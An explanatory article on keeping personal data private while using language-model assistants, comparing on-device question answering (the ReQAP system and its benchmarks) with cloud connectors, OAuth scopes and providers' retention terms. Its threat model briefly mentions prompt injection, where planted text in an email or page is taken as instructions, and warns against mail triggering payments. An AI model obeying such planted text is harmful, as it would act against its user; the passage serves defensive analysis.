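# Keeping personal data on the device while using cloud language models: exports, service APIs and federated access

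## What a personal assistant needs to see, and who else sees it

A personal assistant is a program that answers questions about its user's life and carries out tasks on the user's behalf. Current assistants run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to read and write it. Their usefulness depends largely on what they can read: mail, calendar, purchases, workouts and messages. But the most capable models run on their providers' servers, so if an assistant can read a user's mail, the provider usually can too. Engineers have several ways to limit what the provider can read, and they are easier to compare using one example question: "How often did I eat Italian food after playing football?"

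*Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025) uses it as the running example. The paper's system, ReQAP, answers such questions on the user's own device.

### Where the evidence lies

The user wants one number, but the evidence for it is scattered across several sources. In Christmann and Weikum's example, a football match may be a row in a workout table, a calendar entry, or a social media post whose only clue is a football icon. The meal is harder to identify because people don't label their dinners "Italian". One clue is an email that mentions a pizza oven, from which a program has to infer the cuisine. A single event can also leave two records, a calendar entry on 11 October and a post on 12 October, and a program that fails to match them will count the event twice.

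To get the number right, a program has to gather every match and every Italian meal, merge duplicates, pair each meal with a match shortly before it, and count the pairs. It also needs a time limit for "after", which should surely include dinner the same evening and probably exclude lunch the next day.

No single service can do this. A workout tracker has the matches but not the meals, and a mail provider has roughly the reverse. Even a very large company may not have everything. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, a help page for its assistant Gemini, lists the apps users can connect, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Wallet, Photos, Maps and YouTube. With those, Gemini could read the calendar entry and the mail about the pizza oven. The list has no workout tracker and no social network from another company, so if a user logs matches on a sports watch and posts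 about them elsewhere, Gemini could not read that part of the evidence.

*Learnings from Data Integration for Augmented Language Models* (Halevy and Dwivedi-Yu, 2023) describes this kind of work in database terms that long predate language models. A *join* feeds the results of one source into another, or uses one to filter the other, for example by using the dates of matches to filter meals. A *union* pools similar records from several sources, such as matches from the workout table and the calendar. Both depend on deciding whether two records concern the same thing, which Halevy and Dwivedi-Yu count among the hardest problems in the field. The order of the steps matters too. A mail service has no list of Italian meals, but software can search it for mail from particular evenings, so it makes sense to start with the matches.

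Even an ordinary life produces a large amount of personal data. The fictional people Christmann and Weikum invented for their tests each have around 40,000 recorded events, most of them songs played. *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, models a user's records as 18 tables, including app use, file activity, locations, calls and workouts. It also adds mail, text messages, social posts and a network of contacts.

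### Models, exports and APIs

A *local model* runs on the user's own phone or computer, so the text it processes need not leave the device. A *cloud model* runs on a provider's servers, so whatever the user types, and any records included with it, must be sent there. Local models have to be smaller. Christmann and Weikum ruled out models with 70 billion or more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) for personal devices, and trained one with 1 billion instead.

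The *assistant provider* is the company that runs the assistant and usually its cloud model. The *services* are the companies that hold the user's records. Google is both, which is convenient for its users but makes privacy harder to think about.

An assistant can get records from a service through an *export* or a *service API*. An export is a file that the service produces on request, usually covering everything up to one date. A service API is an interface through which software asks for particular records or actions, such as the calendar entries for 11 October, one request at a time. A *connector* is a link that lets an assistant call such an API on the user's behalf. Its *scope* is the stated extent of the permission, which can be as broad as "read all mail".

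The model still has to find the right records in whatever data arrives, and the common technique for this is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in systems that let language models work with data, describes the usual form. Software converts the question and each passage in a store into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. It then gives the model the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's, and the model writes an answer from them.

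RAG works well when a few passages are enough, as with "When is my dentist's appointment?" It works badly for the football question because one missed email changes the count. According to Christmann and Weikum, the relevant records for such a question can run well past 100,000 tokens, the word fragments used to measure a model's input. They also found in 2025 that models struggled to count and group hundreds of events even when they could read them all, so a larger input limit would not have solved the problem.

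### Copying the records or querying them in place

Companies with many databases faced a similar choice in the 1990s. *Research Problems in Data Warehousing* (Widom, 1995) contrasted an "eager" approach with a "lazy" one. In the eager approach, software extracts records from every source in advance, translates them into a common format, and merges them into one repository, called a data warehouse. Questions are then answered from the warehouse without accessing the sources. In the lazy approach, software retrieves data only when someone asks a question. It works out which sources are relevant, sends each its own query, and merges the results.

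*Materialisation* is the eager approach applied to a person: copying records out of the services into one store and answering from the copy.

| | Copying into one store | Querying in place |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | As of the last copy | As of the moment of asking |
| Speed | High, since the data is already together | Limited by the slowest source, again for every question |
| A source is unavailable | The store still answers | The answer is late or incomplete |
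| Old records | The store can keep what a service later drops | Only what the service still has |
| Number of copies | One more full copy, besides the originals | No lasting full copy |

Widom recommended querying in place for information that changes quickly and for needs that nobody can predict, and copying for users who want speed and don't need the latest state. The football question suits a copy by these criteria, because it covers months or years, involves heavy processing, and loses little if yesterday's match is missing. "Has my flight moved?" is better answered by querying in place, since flight times can change quickly. A personal assistant has to handle both kinds of question, so the hybrid that Widom mentions in passing, with some records in the store and others fetched on demand, may suit it best.

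Widom notes that the lazy approach is not feasible where a source does not permit queries. Her "snapshot sources" offer only periodic dumps of their data, so software can detect changes only by comparing one dump with the next. A service that offers an export but no API is a snapshot source.

For a company, this is mostly a matter of cost and convenience, but for a person the number of copies matters more, because each copy is another thing that somebody can steal. Copying mail to the store at home also leaves the originals with the mail provider, and deleting a mail at the provider does not delete the copy at home.

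Querying data in place can still expose it to the assistant provider. If an API returns 600 emails so that the provider's cloud model can search them for mentions of pizza, the provider has received all 600, regardless of what happens to them afterwards. *Federated access* is stricter because each source processes its own records and returns only results.

### Exposure

*Exposure* means which party can read which of four things:

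- **The question.** The football question gives away little. "How often did I drink before driving to work?" gives away a lot, whatever the answer.
- **The raw records.** These are the mails, calendar entries, workouts and posts themselves.
- **The intermediate results.** Software produces these on the way to the answer: search terms, the list of dates on which the user played, the handful of mails that matched.
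- **The answer.** Here it is a number.

It is easy to forget that intermediate results can also reveal personal data. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that when a language model only answered questions, its operator could protect privacy at one place, by filtering the answer. A system that works with data also leaks information through its queries, the rows it retrieves and the arguments it passes to other software. To answer the football question, for example, the assistant might get the match dates from the workout service and then search the mailbox for those evenings. The mail provider could then tell from the search requests when something of interest happened, even though it never received a workout record.

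Five parties might read the data. The *services* already hold their own raw records, so the issue is what else they learn. The *assistant provider* may see a great deal or very little, depending on the design. *Other software on the device* includes any app or browser extension with permission to read files or pages. *Outside attackers* may break into any of these places or use prompt injection, where a model mistakes text they planted in an email, document or web page for instructions. *Courts and governments* can order a company to hand over what it holds, or seize the device. Attackers and courts depend on what somebody else has kept, so how long each party stores data matters as much as what it can see at the time.

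Each design below gets a score on this grid of four things and five parties. The fewer cells in which a party can read something it could not read before, the better. The crudest method serves as an example. The user downloads exports from the workout tracker, calendar, mailbox and social network, pastes them all into a cloud chatbot (if they fit), and asks a question.

| Who can read it? | Question | Raw records | Intermediate results | Answer |
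|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | No | Their own, as before | No | No |
| Assistant provider | Yes | Yes, everything pasted | Yes | Yes |
| Other software on the device | If it can read the browser page | If it can read the export files | Only what the chatbot displays | If it can read the browser page |
| Outside attackers | Through the chat account or the device | Through the chat account, the device or a service | Through the provider's systems | Through the chat account or the device |
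| Courts and governments | From the provider's stored chats or the device | From the provider, the device or a service | From the provider, if it keeps them | From the provider's stored chats or the device |

The problem is in the assistant provider's row. Before the user pasted anything, four services each held part of the data. Now one company has all of it, including thousands of records unrelated to football or food. Much of a mailbox is also written by other people, who had no say in sharing it. The services' row shows that they learn surprisingly little. They can see that the user asked for an export but not why, whereas a connector that searches the mailbox would have shown the mail provider what the assistant was looking for.

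The grid records who can read the data, but not what they do with it. That depends on the provider's terms, which change. According to Google's help page, Google also uses data from connected apps to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. In October, Sood (2026) reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that Google had updated its privacy policy to make clear that it could use information shared through Personal Intelligence, the feature that connects those apps, to personalise advertising. By default, Google does not use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos for targeted advertising, but connecting them to eligible services could change that. Users can disconnect the apps, but data that Google has already saved may remain in their search history. Users have much less need to follow such changes when the provider cannot read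 their records.

### From the Memex to the assistant

People wanted all their records in one place long before language models existed. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described, in the essay *As We May Think*, a desk called the "memex" that would hold all of a person's books, records and communications on microfilm. A Microsoft team used the idea as a blueprint for software, and *MyLifeBits* (Gemmell, Bell and Lueder, 2006) described the result, a single database that replaced separate "islands" of mail, photos and finances and held 245,371 items from Gordon Bell's life, or 107.6 gigabytes. The team left legal and social questions outside the scope of its research, but it discovered one drawback of a private copy when it lost four months of captured web pages to a hard drive failure. In 2023 a panel at SIGMOD, a leading database conference, asked whether "Personal Data for Personal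 Use" was vision or reality. Its description in ACM SIGMOD's *Panel Discussions* (2023) argued that cheap disks, mobile phones and better AI had made the vision much more realistic. Weikum was one of the panellists. The abstract, *Personal Data for Personal Use* (2023), also points to the Solid project, which would keep all of a user's data in a "pod" and have developers redesign applications to fetch it from there. The panel's two moderators, Alon Halevy and Wang-Chiew Tan, later wrote *Personal Manifold* (2024) with Li. Christmann and Weikum cite that paper when they describe reconciling convenience with keeping the data on the user's own devices as a challenge. *Lifelogging As An Extreme Form of Personal Information Management* (2024) predicted that the major internet companies would themselves offer conversational access to personal data, as Gemini now does, and that this would raise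 privacy problems.

### Five positions

People who want a personal assistant without exposing their data disagree about where the records should be stored and which machine should read them. Some would have the user export everything to the device and let a local model answer from the copy, so that no company sees even the question. Others would leave the records with the services, which already have them, and let the assistant fetch what it needs for each question through their APIs. Supporters of *delegation* want a local model to handle the private request and send a rewritten or partial version to a cloud model for help. Another group would send the data to the cloud, but into a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that keeps the data it works on hidden from the machine's operator. Advocates of federated access want each source to process its own records and return only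 results. Christmann and Weikum recommend this approach for future research but concede that it is unrealistic on mobile phones as they are now set up.

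## Export the data once and answer on the device

The case for running an assistant entirely on the user's own machine is that a company cannot leak, sell or hand over records it never received. Christmann and Weikum argue that full control over sensitive data is a top priority for users, and that ideally both the data and all the processing should stay on the owner's phone, tablet or PC. In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) add that every query reveals what the user is looking for, and that every uploaded document ends up on infrastructure the user does not control. In their view, assistants such as ChatGPT reverse the architecture of Bush's memex, which he imagined as a device on its owner's desk, by doing the same job on somebody else's server.

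With this design, users don't have to trust anybody's privacy policy. They can check that the assistant needs no server by switching off the network and asking again.

It is hard to get correct answers from small models, especially when a question involves counting. Tan, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *TimelineQA*, two years before ReQAP. They generated 3,000 "lifelogs" for invented people, each simulating a private collection of one person's records from many services. The lifelogs held 128 million short entries in total, such as "I had lunch. I ate Indian food." The best model for complex questions answered 59% correctly when given exactly the records it needed, and about 33% when software had to find them first. Even with the right records, accuracy fell from 85.1% for questions that depended on at most 10 records to 4.3% for those that depended on more than 1,000. Part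 of that fall occurred because models at the time accepted only short inputs, which cut off about a fifth of the records. But the model also failed on a question that needed only 47 records, which asked in which year the user bought the most facial wash.

Tan and colleagues collected about 600 questions from seven people. The most common kind needed only one record, such as the name of the company that repaired the air conditioning, so a local assistant that can't count would still be useful, though not for the football question.

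### Turning the question into a plan

Christmann and Weikum built ReQAP to combine two common methods, because neither can handle the football question alone.

With RAG, a language model receives the relevant records as text and has to count them itself. When Christmann and Weikum tuned a RAG system for comparison, it worked best with 100 records in its input, and more than 500 did not fit. In *Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources*, a dissertation that includes ReQAP, Christmann (2025) works through the football question with 67 football records and 34 Italian meals. Even a perfect search would return 101 records, more than the number that worked best.

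In the other method, a language model translates the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a program runs the query. Programs count 3,000 rows as reliably as three. But an SQL query has to name a column, and the user's data has no column called "cuisine". The query could search the text of every mail for the word "Italian", but the mail about the pizza oven doesn't contain that word.

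ReQAP uses language models to read and ordinary code to count. It first converts every record into an *event*, a set of key-value pairs. A football match recorded by a sports watch has pairs such as "workout type: football" and "end time: 19:43", while a social media post has little more than a timestamp and its text.

A language model then turns the question into an *operator tree*: a set of steps, such as retrieve, extract, filter, join and count, that a program can execute. The model does not write the whole tree at once. On each call it writes one operator and leaves the rest as a simpler question for the next call. For the football question, this goes roughly as follows:

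- "How often did I eat Italian food after playing football?" becomes a count of the times "I ate Italian food after playing football".
- Those times become a join of two lists, "I played football" and "I ate Italian food". The join keeps pairs that fall on the same date, with the meal starting no earlier than the match ended.
- "I ate Italian food" becomes a filter on "I ate something", which keeps only events whose cuisine is Italian.
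- The process stops when the only questions left are simple searches, such as "I played football".

The join requires a definition of "after", and the one used here is rather strict because a pizza at half past midnight after a late match would not count.

The program then executes the tree from the bottom up. In Christmann's example, it goes like this:

| Operator | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
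| RETRIEVE | Finds events for "I played football" | 67 events |
| EXTRACT | Adds the date and time each match ended | 67 events |
| RETRIEVE | Finds events for "I ate something" | 117 events |
| EXTRACT | Adds the cuisine of each meal | 117 events |
| FILTER | Keeps the Italian meals | 34 events |
| EXTRACT | Adds the date and time each meal started | 34 events |
| JOIN | Pairs meals with earlier matches on the same day | 6 pairs |
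| APPLY | Counts the pairs | 6 |

The model that writes the tree is not given any records, so this stage could also run in the cloud, which would make it a form of delegation. To make it work on a device, Christmann and Weikum fine-tuned (trained further) a model with 1 billion parameters on trees written by GPT-4o, a cloud model from OpenAI. They wrote trees by hand for 40 questions and gave GPT-4o the most relevant of these as examples when it wrote trees for thousands of training questions. They kept only the trees that produced the right answer.

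### Finding and reading the records

RETRIEVE has a harder job than an ordinary search engine. It has to find nearly every relevant event among some 40,000, without adding many irrelevant ones, and it has to be fast. It works in five steps:

1. A fast search model called SPLADE scores the events against the query. ReQAP keeps everything with even a weak match.
2. ReQAP looks for key-value pairs that many of these candidates share, such as "source: mail" or "workout type: gym".
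3. A small classifier labels each of these patterns as relevant, irrelevant or partly relevant. For the football query, ReQAP can discard all gym workouts at once instead of checking each one.
4. A second classifier checks the events from the partly relevant groups one by one.
5. ReQAP merges events whose time spans overlap, on the assumption that they describe the same thing.

The merging rule works when a calendar entry and a sports watch both record the same match. It looks less reliable for Christmann and Weikum's example of a duplicate, a pizza dinner in the calendar for the evening of 11 October and a post about it at 09:47 the next morning, because the two times do not overlap. The phrase "yesterday evening" in the post shows that it is about the same dinner, and in Christmann's example EXTRACT does work out the earlier date. But EXTRACT runs after RETRIEVE has merged the duplicates,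 so if the steps work as described, the two records might remain as two separate dinners.

EXTRACT supplies the missing columns using a very small language model, with at most 139 million parameters. The model receives the name of the missing key, the event, and some facts about the user, such as a list of friends, and writes a short phrase. Given the key "cuisine" and the mail that mentions a pizza oven, it writes "Italian". Running the model on thousands of events takes time, so if at least 70% of the first 50 events take their value from the same existing key, ReQAP copies the values from that key for the rest without calling the model.

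The pizza mail also shows how EXTRACT can lead to a wrong count. It is an invitation, sent on 15 October, to dinner the following Sunday, when the user also posted about a home win, with a football icon. The match and the dinner should therefore count as a pair, but the mail only shows that the user planned to eat pizza. If the guests cancelled, the count would be one too high, and the error couldn't be detected from the mail.

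### How often the answers are right

Real mailboxes are too private to publish, so Christmann and Weikum built a benchmark, PERQA, from invented people. Colleagues filled in 30-field questionnaires for 20 fictional personas, covering family, jobs, hobbies and favourite food. Software then generated about 40,000 events for each persona, first creating each event as a database row. A language model rewrote events such as restaurant visits and birthday parties as mails, calendar entries or posts, while most songs, films, workouts and purchases stayed as rows. ReQAP gets only the new text for the rewritten events. The answer key for PERQA's 3,567 questions comes from the original rows. Christmann and Weikum checked 100 of the answers by hand, and 97 were correct.

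The main measure is Hit@1, the share of questions for which the system's single answer is exactly right. In the bracketed figures, a numeric answer within 10% of the correct value also counts as right.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | Fine-tuned model (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 0.149 (0.20) | 0.123 (0.18) | 0.029 (0.06) |
| SQL generation | 0.319 (0.44) | 0.239 (0.33) | 0.315 (0.47) |
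| ReQAP | 0.386 (0.52) | 0.322 (0.46) | 0.380 (0.53) |

ReQAP beats the other methods with every model, and the version that fits on a personal device does about as well as the one that uses GPT-4o. But ReQAP still gets more than 60% of the questions wrong. It does better on questions about order or groups, such as "Which four restaurants do I go to the most?", where the GPT-4o version scored above 0.5. The same version scored 0.236 on questions that need a join, like the football question.

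The acceptable tolerance depends on the question. Someone who wants to know roughly how much they spent online last year may be happy with an error of 10%. But when the right answer is a count of six, a 10% tolerance doesn't help, because five and seven are both more than 10% off.

The small model nearly tied with GPT-4o, but it had trained on questions from PERQA, while GPT-4o saw only eight worked examples at each step. Christmann and Weikum also tested ReQAP, without further training, on the 42 question templates from TimelineQA, adapted to PERQA's personas. There the small model scored 0.313 and GPT-4o scored 0.357. The best result, 0.369, came from plain RAG with Llama 3.3, so ReQAP's advantage seems to depend on the kind of question. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the near-tie is weak evidence of how the small model would compare with current cloud models.

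Christmann and Weikum tested ReQAP with parts removed. On a separate set of questions, the complete system with the small model scored 0.396. Writing the whole tree in one go lowered the score to 0.356, and removing the classifiers from RETRIEVE lowered it to 0.269. When EXTRACT could only copy existing keys and not infer new ones, the score fell to 0.138. Christmann reports that ReQAP also scored much lower when it could read only some of the user's data. It scored 0.236 with only structured records, such as workouts and purchases, and 0.189 with only mails, calendar entries and posts.

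Of 50 wrong answers examined, half came from an incorrect tree, 28% from RETRIEVE and 22% from EXTRACT. Tripling the size of the planning model, which builds the tree, from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the score only from 0.396 to 0.400. The size of the models that read the records mattered far more. With the largest readers, even a 135-million-parameter planner scored 0.356, while the 3-billion-parameter planner with the smallest readers scored 0.193. This is encouraging for answering on the device, because even the largest readers are small enough for a personal computer.

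ReQAP took an average of 12 seconds per question, with a median of 3.6 seconds, but Christmann measured this on a workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. A phone would presumably be much slower.

There is little outside evidence on ReQAP. The leaderboard on the project's web page, Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *The ReQAP Method*, lists only ReQAP and the baselines that Christmann and Weikum ran themselves. *The EpisTwin* (2026) describes a later system for personal data, but its own test has 71 synthetic records and 100 questions, which is too small to show whether a system can count hundreds of events. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) gives some support for the general approach. It describes a model that had to sort a long list of entries by meaning and then answer a question about the totals. The model wrote code that went through the entries in batches, classified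 each one and kept count. ReQAP divides the work in a similar way, but it relies on operators that somebody had to design in advance.

### Twenty students with the network switched off

Christmann and Weikum paid 20 undergraduates to try ReQAP, because tests on invented personas can't show whether it works on real data. The students exported their own records from services such as Apple, Netflix and Spotify and ran ReQAP on their laptops, in a software package with no internet access. The researchers received the questions and the students' judgments, but none of the records.

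Each student wrote about 100 questions and then chose 20 that their data could answer. This selection favours ReQAP, because many of the original questions asked for data that the exports left out. Spotify's export, for example, did not include the genre or album of a song. The chosen questions did resemble those in the benchmark, since for 94% of them ReQAP produced a tree with the same structure as one from PERQA.

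The students judged about 28% of the answers fully correct and 41% "almost correct". The 41% probably includes the 28%. The students also tried 20 questions from PERQA on their own data, and Christmann and Weikum call those results "even better", with 45% exactly right and 60% when near misses count. If the 28% and 41% were separate, 69% of the earlier answers would have been acceptable, which is more than 60%. However, the students had to choose between correct, almost correct and incorrect, which suggests that the figures are separate. The paper's appendix doesn't resolve this, and Christmann's dissertation repeats the same wording.

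Under that interpretation, ReQAP gave a useful answer to about two in five questions. The students used an early version with an older planning model and some of the smallest readers, so the final version might do better.

ReQAP can give a wrong answer even when it retrieves the right information. When a student asked for their most expensive purchase, the correct one was among the top results. But ReQAP had also retrieved a mailing-list message about an apartment to rent for €730, misclassified it as a purchase, and gave €730 as the answer.

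Users can at least catch some of these mistakes. ReQAP shows each step of the tree and the records behind it, so the student could see that the "purchase" was an advertisement. In *The REQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025), the students rated their certainty about whether an answer was right at 8.6 out of 10, and their understanding of the steps at 7.0. But a missing record is harder to spot than one that doesn't belong, and missing records also distort a count.

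### What a one-time copy costs

ReQAP assumes that the user has *materialised* the data by exporting it from every account into one store. Christmann and Weikum, who designed ReQAP, consider this harmless for invented personas and in a controlled study but a concern for real users, and it is the main objection to their design. They would prefer a system that reaches the data only through the services' APIs, which leads towards federated access.

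An exported copy starts to go out of date as soon as the user makes it. ReQAP's public demo avoids the problem by setting the current date to 25 November 2024, the date of the last record in PERQA, because a search for "this year" might otherwise return nothing. Real users need answers for the actual date. An empty answer would at least warn them that something is wrong, but a partial one might not. If a user exports everything on 10 October and asks on 31 October how often they played football that month, ReQAP will count only the matches from the first ten days and give the total with no sign that it is too low.

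The export also puts data that was spread across several services into one folder on the user's laptop. Somebody who broke into the user's Spotify account would learn about their taste in music, and somebody who broke into the workout tracker would learn when they were out running. Somebody who stole the folder would get both, together with the mail, calendar and purchases. ReQAP converts the data to a common format and merges records of the same event, which would make it easier for both the owner and a thief to use. The overall risk depends on how likely such a theft is compared with a break-in at a provider.

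Finally, an assistant can use an exported copy to answer questions, but not to act for the user. Moving a dinner in an exported calendar file does not move it in the real calendar. Even some simple questions need live data, such as Christmann's example, "what's the next bus to my work place?" ReQAP could find the workplace address in the user's records, but it would need other tools to get the user's current location and the bus timetable. Christmann leaves such tools to future research, and warns that an assistant with access to a bank account must never let an incoming mail trigger a payment.

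People who mostly ask about the past may not mind much if the export is out of date. A count of last year's matches will not change, and a user could repeat the export every few months, though some services make this much harder than others.

### Keeping the copy up to date

Newer software can update a copy without repeating the whole export. For example, msgvault downloads a user's complete Gmail archive and searches it offline. After the first download, it fetches only new or changed messages. In February 2026 it supported only Gmail, but by July it could also copy Google Calendar, Microsoft Teams and mail from any standard server.

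Exporting the data once works because many services track changes for the programs that use their APIs. *MemShift* (2026), a study of personal memory for AI systems, simulates the documented rules of several of these services. Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive give the program a marker of where it left off, which it sends with its next request to receive only what has changed since. If Gmail or Calendar no longer accepts the marker, the program has to download everything again. The marker for Google's contacts expires after seven days, so a laptop that is off for two weeks would have to download all the contacts again. With Slack, the program instead requests messages newer than a certain time, which by itself would miss later edits to older messages.

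Refreshing the copy largely keeps it from going stale, but is less simple than a one-time export. The computer has to store a lasting permission to read the user's mailbox, and somebody who steals that permission could read future mail as well as old mail. Refreshing also depends on each service having an API. For the football question, msgvault could keep the mail and calendar up to date, but the workouts and most of the social media posts would still have to come from exports. The refreshed copy is also still one large collection in one place.

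### Who can read what

If the user exports the data once and ReQAP runs entirely on the device, the exposure grid looks like this:

| Who can read it? | Question | Raw records | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | No | Their own, as before | No | No |
| Assistant provider | No | No | No | No |
| Other software on the device | If it can read ReQAP's window or files | If it can read the export files | If it can read ReQAP's window or files | If it can read ReQAP's window or files |
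| Outside attackers | Through the device | Through the device or a service | Through the device | Through the device |
| Courts and governments | From the device, if it keeps them | From the device or a service | From the device, if it keeps them | From the device, if it keeps it |

The assistant provider receives nothing only if every model that reads the copy is local. msgvault, for example, lets AI programs such as Claude Desktop search the archive. The archive stays on the user's computer, but Claude is a cloud model, so its provider receives the user's question and every email the search returns.

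## Leave the data with the services and query it through their APIs

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions about a user's mail without an export. The user connects an account once, and the assistant then fetches records through the service's API when a question requires them.

Querying the services directly avoids most of the problems of a one-time copy. The records are current, so an answer can include a match that ended an hour ago. The laptop holds no second archive to steal, and the user can withdraw permission later. The user can choose the provider's strongest model instead of one small enough for a phone. A connected assistant can also take actions: ReQAP can count the dinners after football, but Claude could also invite the team to the next one. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can reply to mail in Gmail, create and change events in Google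 Calendar, and share files in Google Drive.

*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes an errand that suits this design well. Woodward, a Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, was in line at a tyre shop and didn't know the family minivan's tyre size or licence plate. Gemini supplied the tyre size, read the plate from a picture in Google Photos, and identified the van's trim by searching Gmail. Few people would export years of photos in advance for such a question. Woodward also argues that because the data is already at Google, users don't have to send it anywhere else. This is true when Gemini searches Gmail, but a user who connects Gmail to Claude or ChatGPT gives a second company access to their email.

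### How a connector works

To connect an account, the assistant sends the user to the service's own sign-in page, which lists what the assistant wants to do and asks the user to agree. The page uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give software access to an account without telling it their password. If the user agrees, the service issues an *access token*, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to later requests as proof of permission. The token works only for certain scopes, which define what the software may do. For example, a Google Drive scope ending in "drive.readonly" lets software read files but not change them. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so many services also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, considers refresh tokens particularly important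 for assistants that keep working long after the user stops typing.

The assistant's software also has to give the model a list of *tools* it can use with the account, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it takes. A mail connector might have one tool for searching the mailbox and another for opening a message. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A developer describes a service's tools once, in a program called an MCP server, and any compatible assistant can then use them. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the servers that issue tokens to implement OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of the standard.

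When a question arrives, the model reads it together with the tool descriptions and writes a call, such as a search of the mailbox for "pizza". The assistant's software attaches the access token and sends the call to the service, which returns the matching records. The software adds these to the model's input, and the model either writes another call or answers. If the model runs in the cloud, the records in its input are on the provider's servers. OpenAI says in a paper on app security that only the retrieved passages of a file enter the conversation, and that it treats them like the rest of the chat.

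### The football question, call by call

Suppose the user has connected a workout tracker, a calendar, a mailbox and a social network to a cloud assistant, and played 60 matches last year. The calls might go like this:

| Call | What the assistant provider receives |
|---|---|
| Workout tracker: list the football workouts | The time of each match, perhaps with heart rate and location |
| Calendar: search for "football" | Matches the user played, but also ones they watched or cancelled |
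| Social network: list last year's posts | Possibly every post, since a word search may miss a football icon |
| Calendar: list events on match evenings | Dinners, and anything else planned for those evenings |
| Mailbox: find messages about Italian meals | Anything from a few dozen messages to the whole mailbox |

The last call has a wide range because the model can search in different ways. It could fetch all the mail from match days, which is 600 messages if the user gets ten a day. That would miss the invitation that mentions a pizza oven, because it arrived several days before the dinner. To find it, the assistant would have to read the mail from the week before each match, which means reading all the mail of someone who plays every week.

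The model could instead search for words such as "pizza", "pasta" and "trattoria". The provider would then receive far fewer messages, including the invitation, but the search would miss a booking confirmation that gives only a restaurant's name. A more accurate count therefore means sending the provider more private records, and the model will probably make this trade-off without asking the user.

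### Planning the calls

ReQAP can search everything at once because all the events are in one store, but a connected assistant has to choose which services to query. Halevy and Dwivedi-Yu list several ways in which sources can overlap. They may hold different facts about the same thing, as when a sports watch records the time a match ended and the calendar has the players' names. They may hold the same kinds of facts about different things, like a work calendar and a private one. One source may contain everything in another, so the model can usually ignore the smaller one. Some sources are also complete for their subject, so the model doesn't need to search any others. A watch is a complete source for the user's matches only if they wear it to every one, and the model has no easy way to find out whether they do.

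A source may also hold the right data but be unable to compute the answer. Halevy and Dwivedi-Yu give the example of a question about the second largest country in Central America. Wolfram Alpha can do the calculation and return the answer. Wikidata, as they describe it, supplies only the area of each country, so the model has to compare them. With personal data, this difference also affects privacy. If a workout service can count workouts, it sends the provider only a number, but if it can only list them, it sends every matching record.

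Other sources accept a query only if it names the item to look up. To find the MIT professors with an h-index (a measure of how often others cite their work) above 100, software has to get the list of professors first, because the site with the h-indexes returns them only for people named in the query. The football question starts with the matches for the same reason.

An empty result may mean that the data doesn't exist or that the search failed to find it. Halevy and Dwivedi-Yu want APIs to distinguish between a malformed query, a nonsensical one, a truly empty answer, and one that may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic warns that some advanced Gmail filters may not work with Claude's connector and that performance may vary with large mailboxes. If a search for restaurant visits finds nothing for one of these reasons, the model may conclude that the user ate at home.

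The assistant also has to detect when two services have recorded the same event. It may do this better than ReQAP, because it can read "yesterday evening" in a post before matching the post to a calendar entry.

In *SPIEVAL*, Ye, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well models handle this kind of search. They simulated ten phone apps, wrote 250 short requests such as "Call my manager", and gave the models tools for searching the apps and acting in them. Each request came with about 17 records, spread over six apps on average. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 57.3% of the tasks, and the average across all models and settings was 35.5%. When Ye and colleagues put the relevant records directly into the models' input, so that the models didn't have to search, the average rose to 66.8%, eliminating nearly half of the failures.

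The models used a plain keyword in 98.5% of their searches, although the tools also offered fuzzy matching. They searched less on the tasks they failed than on those they completed, and often acted on the first plausible record. These tasks end in an action such as a call or a payment, which needs only a few successful searches. The football question is probably harder because it requires a count over a year, which needs many.

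Google has had similar problems with real accounts. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's mail and photos often exceed Gemini's input limit of 1 million tokens by orders of magnitude, so Google's software has to select what the model sees. As a result, a summary of last month's activities may cover only a fraction of them. Gemini may also assume that the user attended an event because there is a confirmation email, the same mistake that the pizza invitation could cause in ReQAP.

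### What the assistants keep

Even when a connector fetches records live, the assistant provider may keep a copy. The table lists the terms for personal accounts in late 2026, based on Anthropic's page, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* and other OpenAI help pages, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | Access to Google data | Storage | Use for training |
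|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Live | With the chat; deletion normally within 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Not directly, but possibly when the data appears in ChatGPT's answers, pasted text or feedback |
| Claude | Live | With the chat, until the user deletes it | Not directly, but if the user allows training on chats, possibly when the data appears in Claude's answers or pasted text |
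| Gemini | On request, but deletions can take days to have an effect | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Not directly on the inbox, but on prompts, answers, summaries, excerpts and inferences |

In June 2026, ChatGPT also let Pro subscribers sync Google Drive, which copied and indexed their files in advance. By October, OpenAI had ended syncing for both individuals and companies and offered only live access. But if ChatGPT's Memory feature is on, OpenAI may still use information from Google apps to personalise later answers. Disconnecting an app does not delete existing chats or memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Withdrawing permission therefore stops the assistant from reading new mail, but mail it has already read may stay in the chat. The same page explains that ChatGPT may also send relevant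 parts of the conversation to the connected app.

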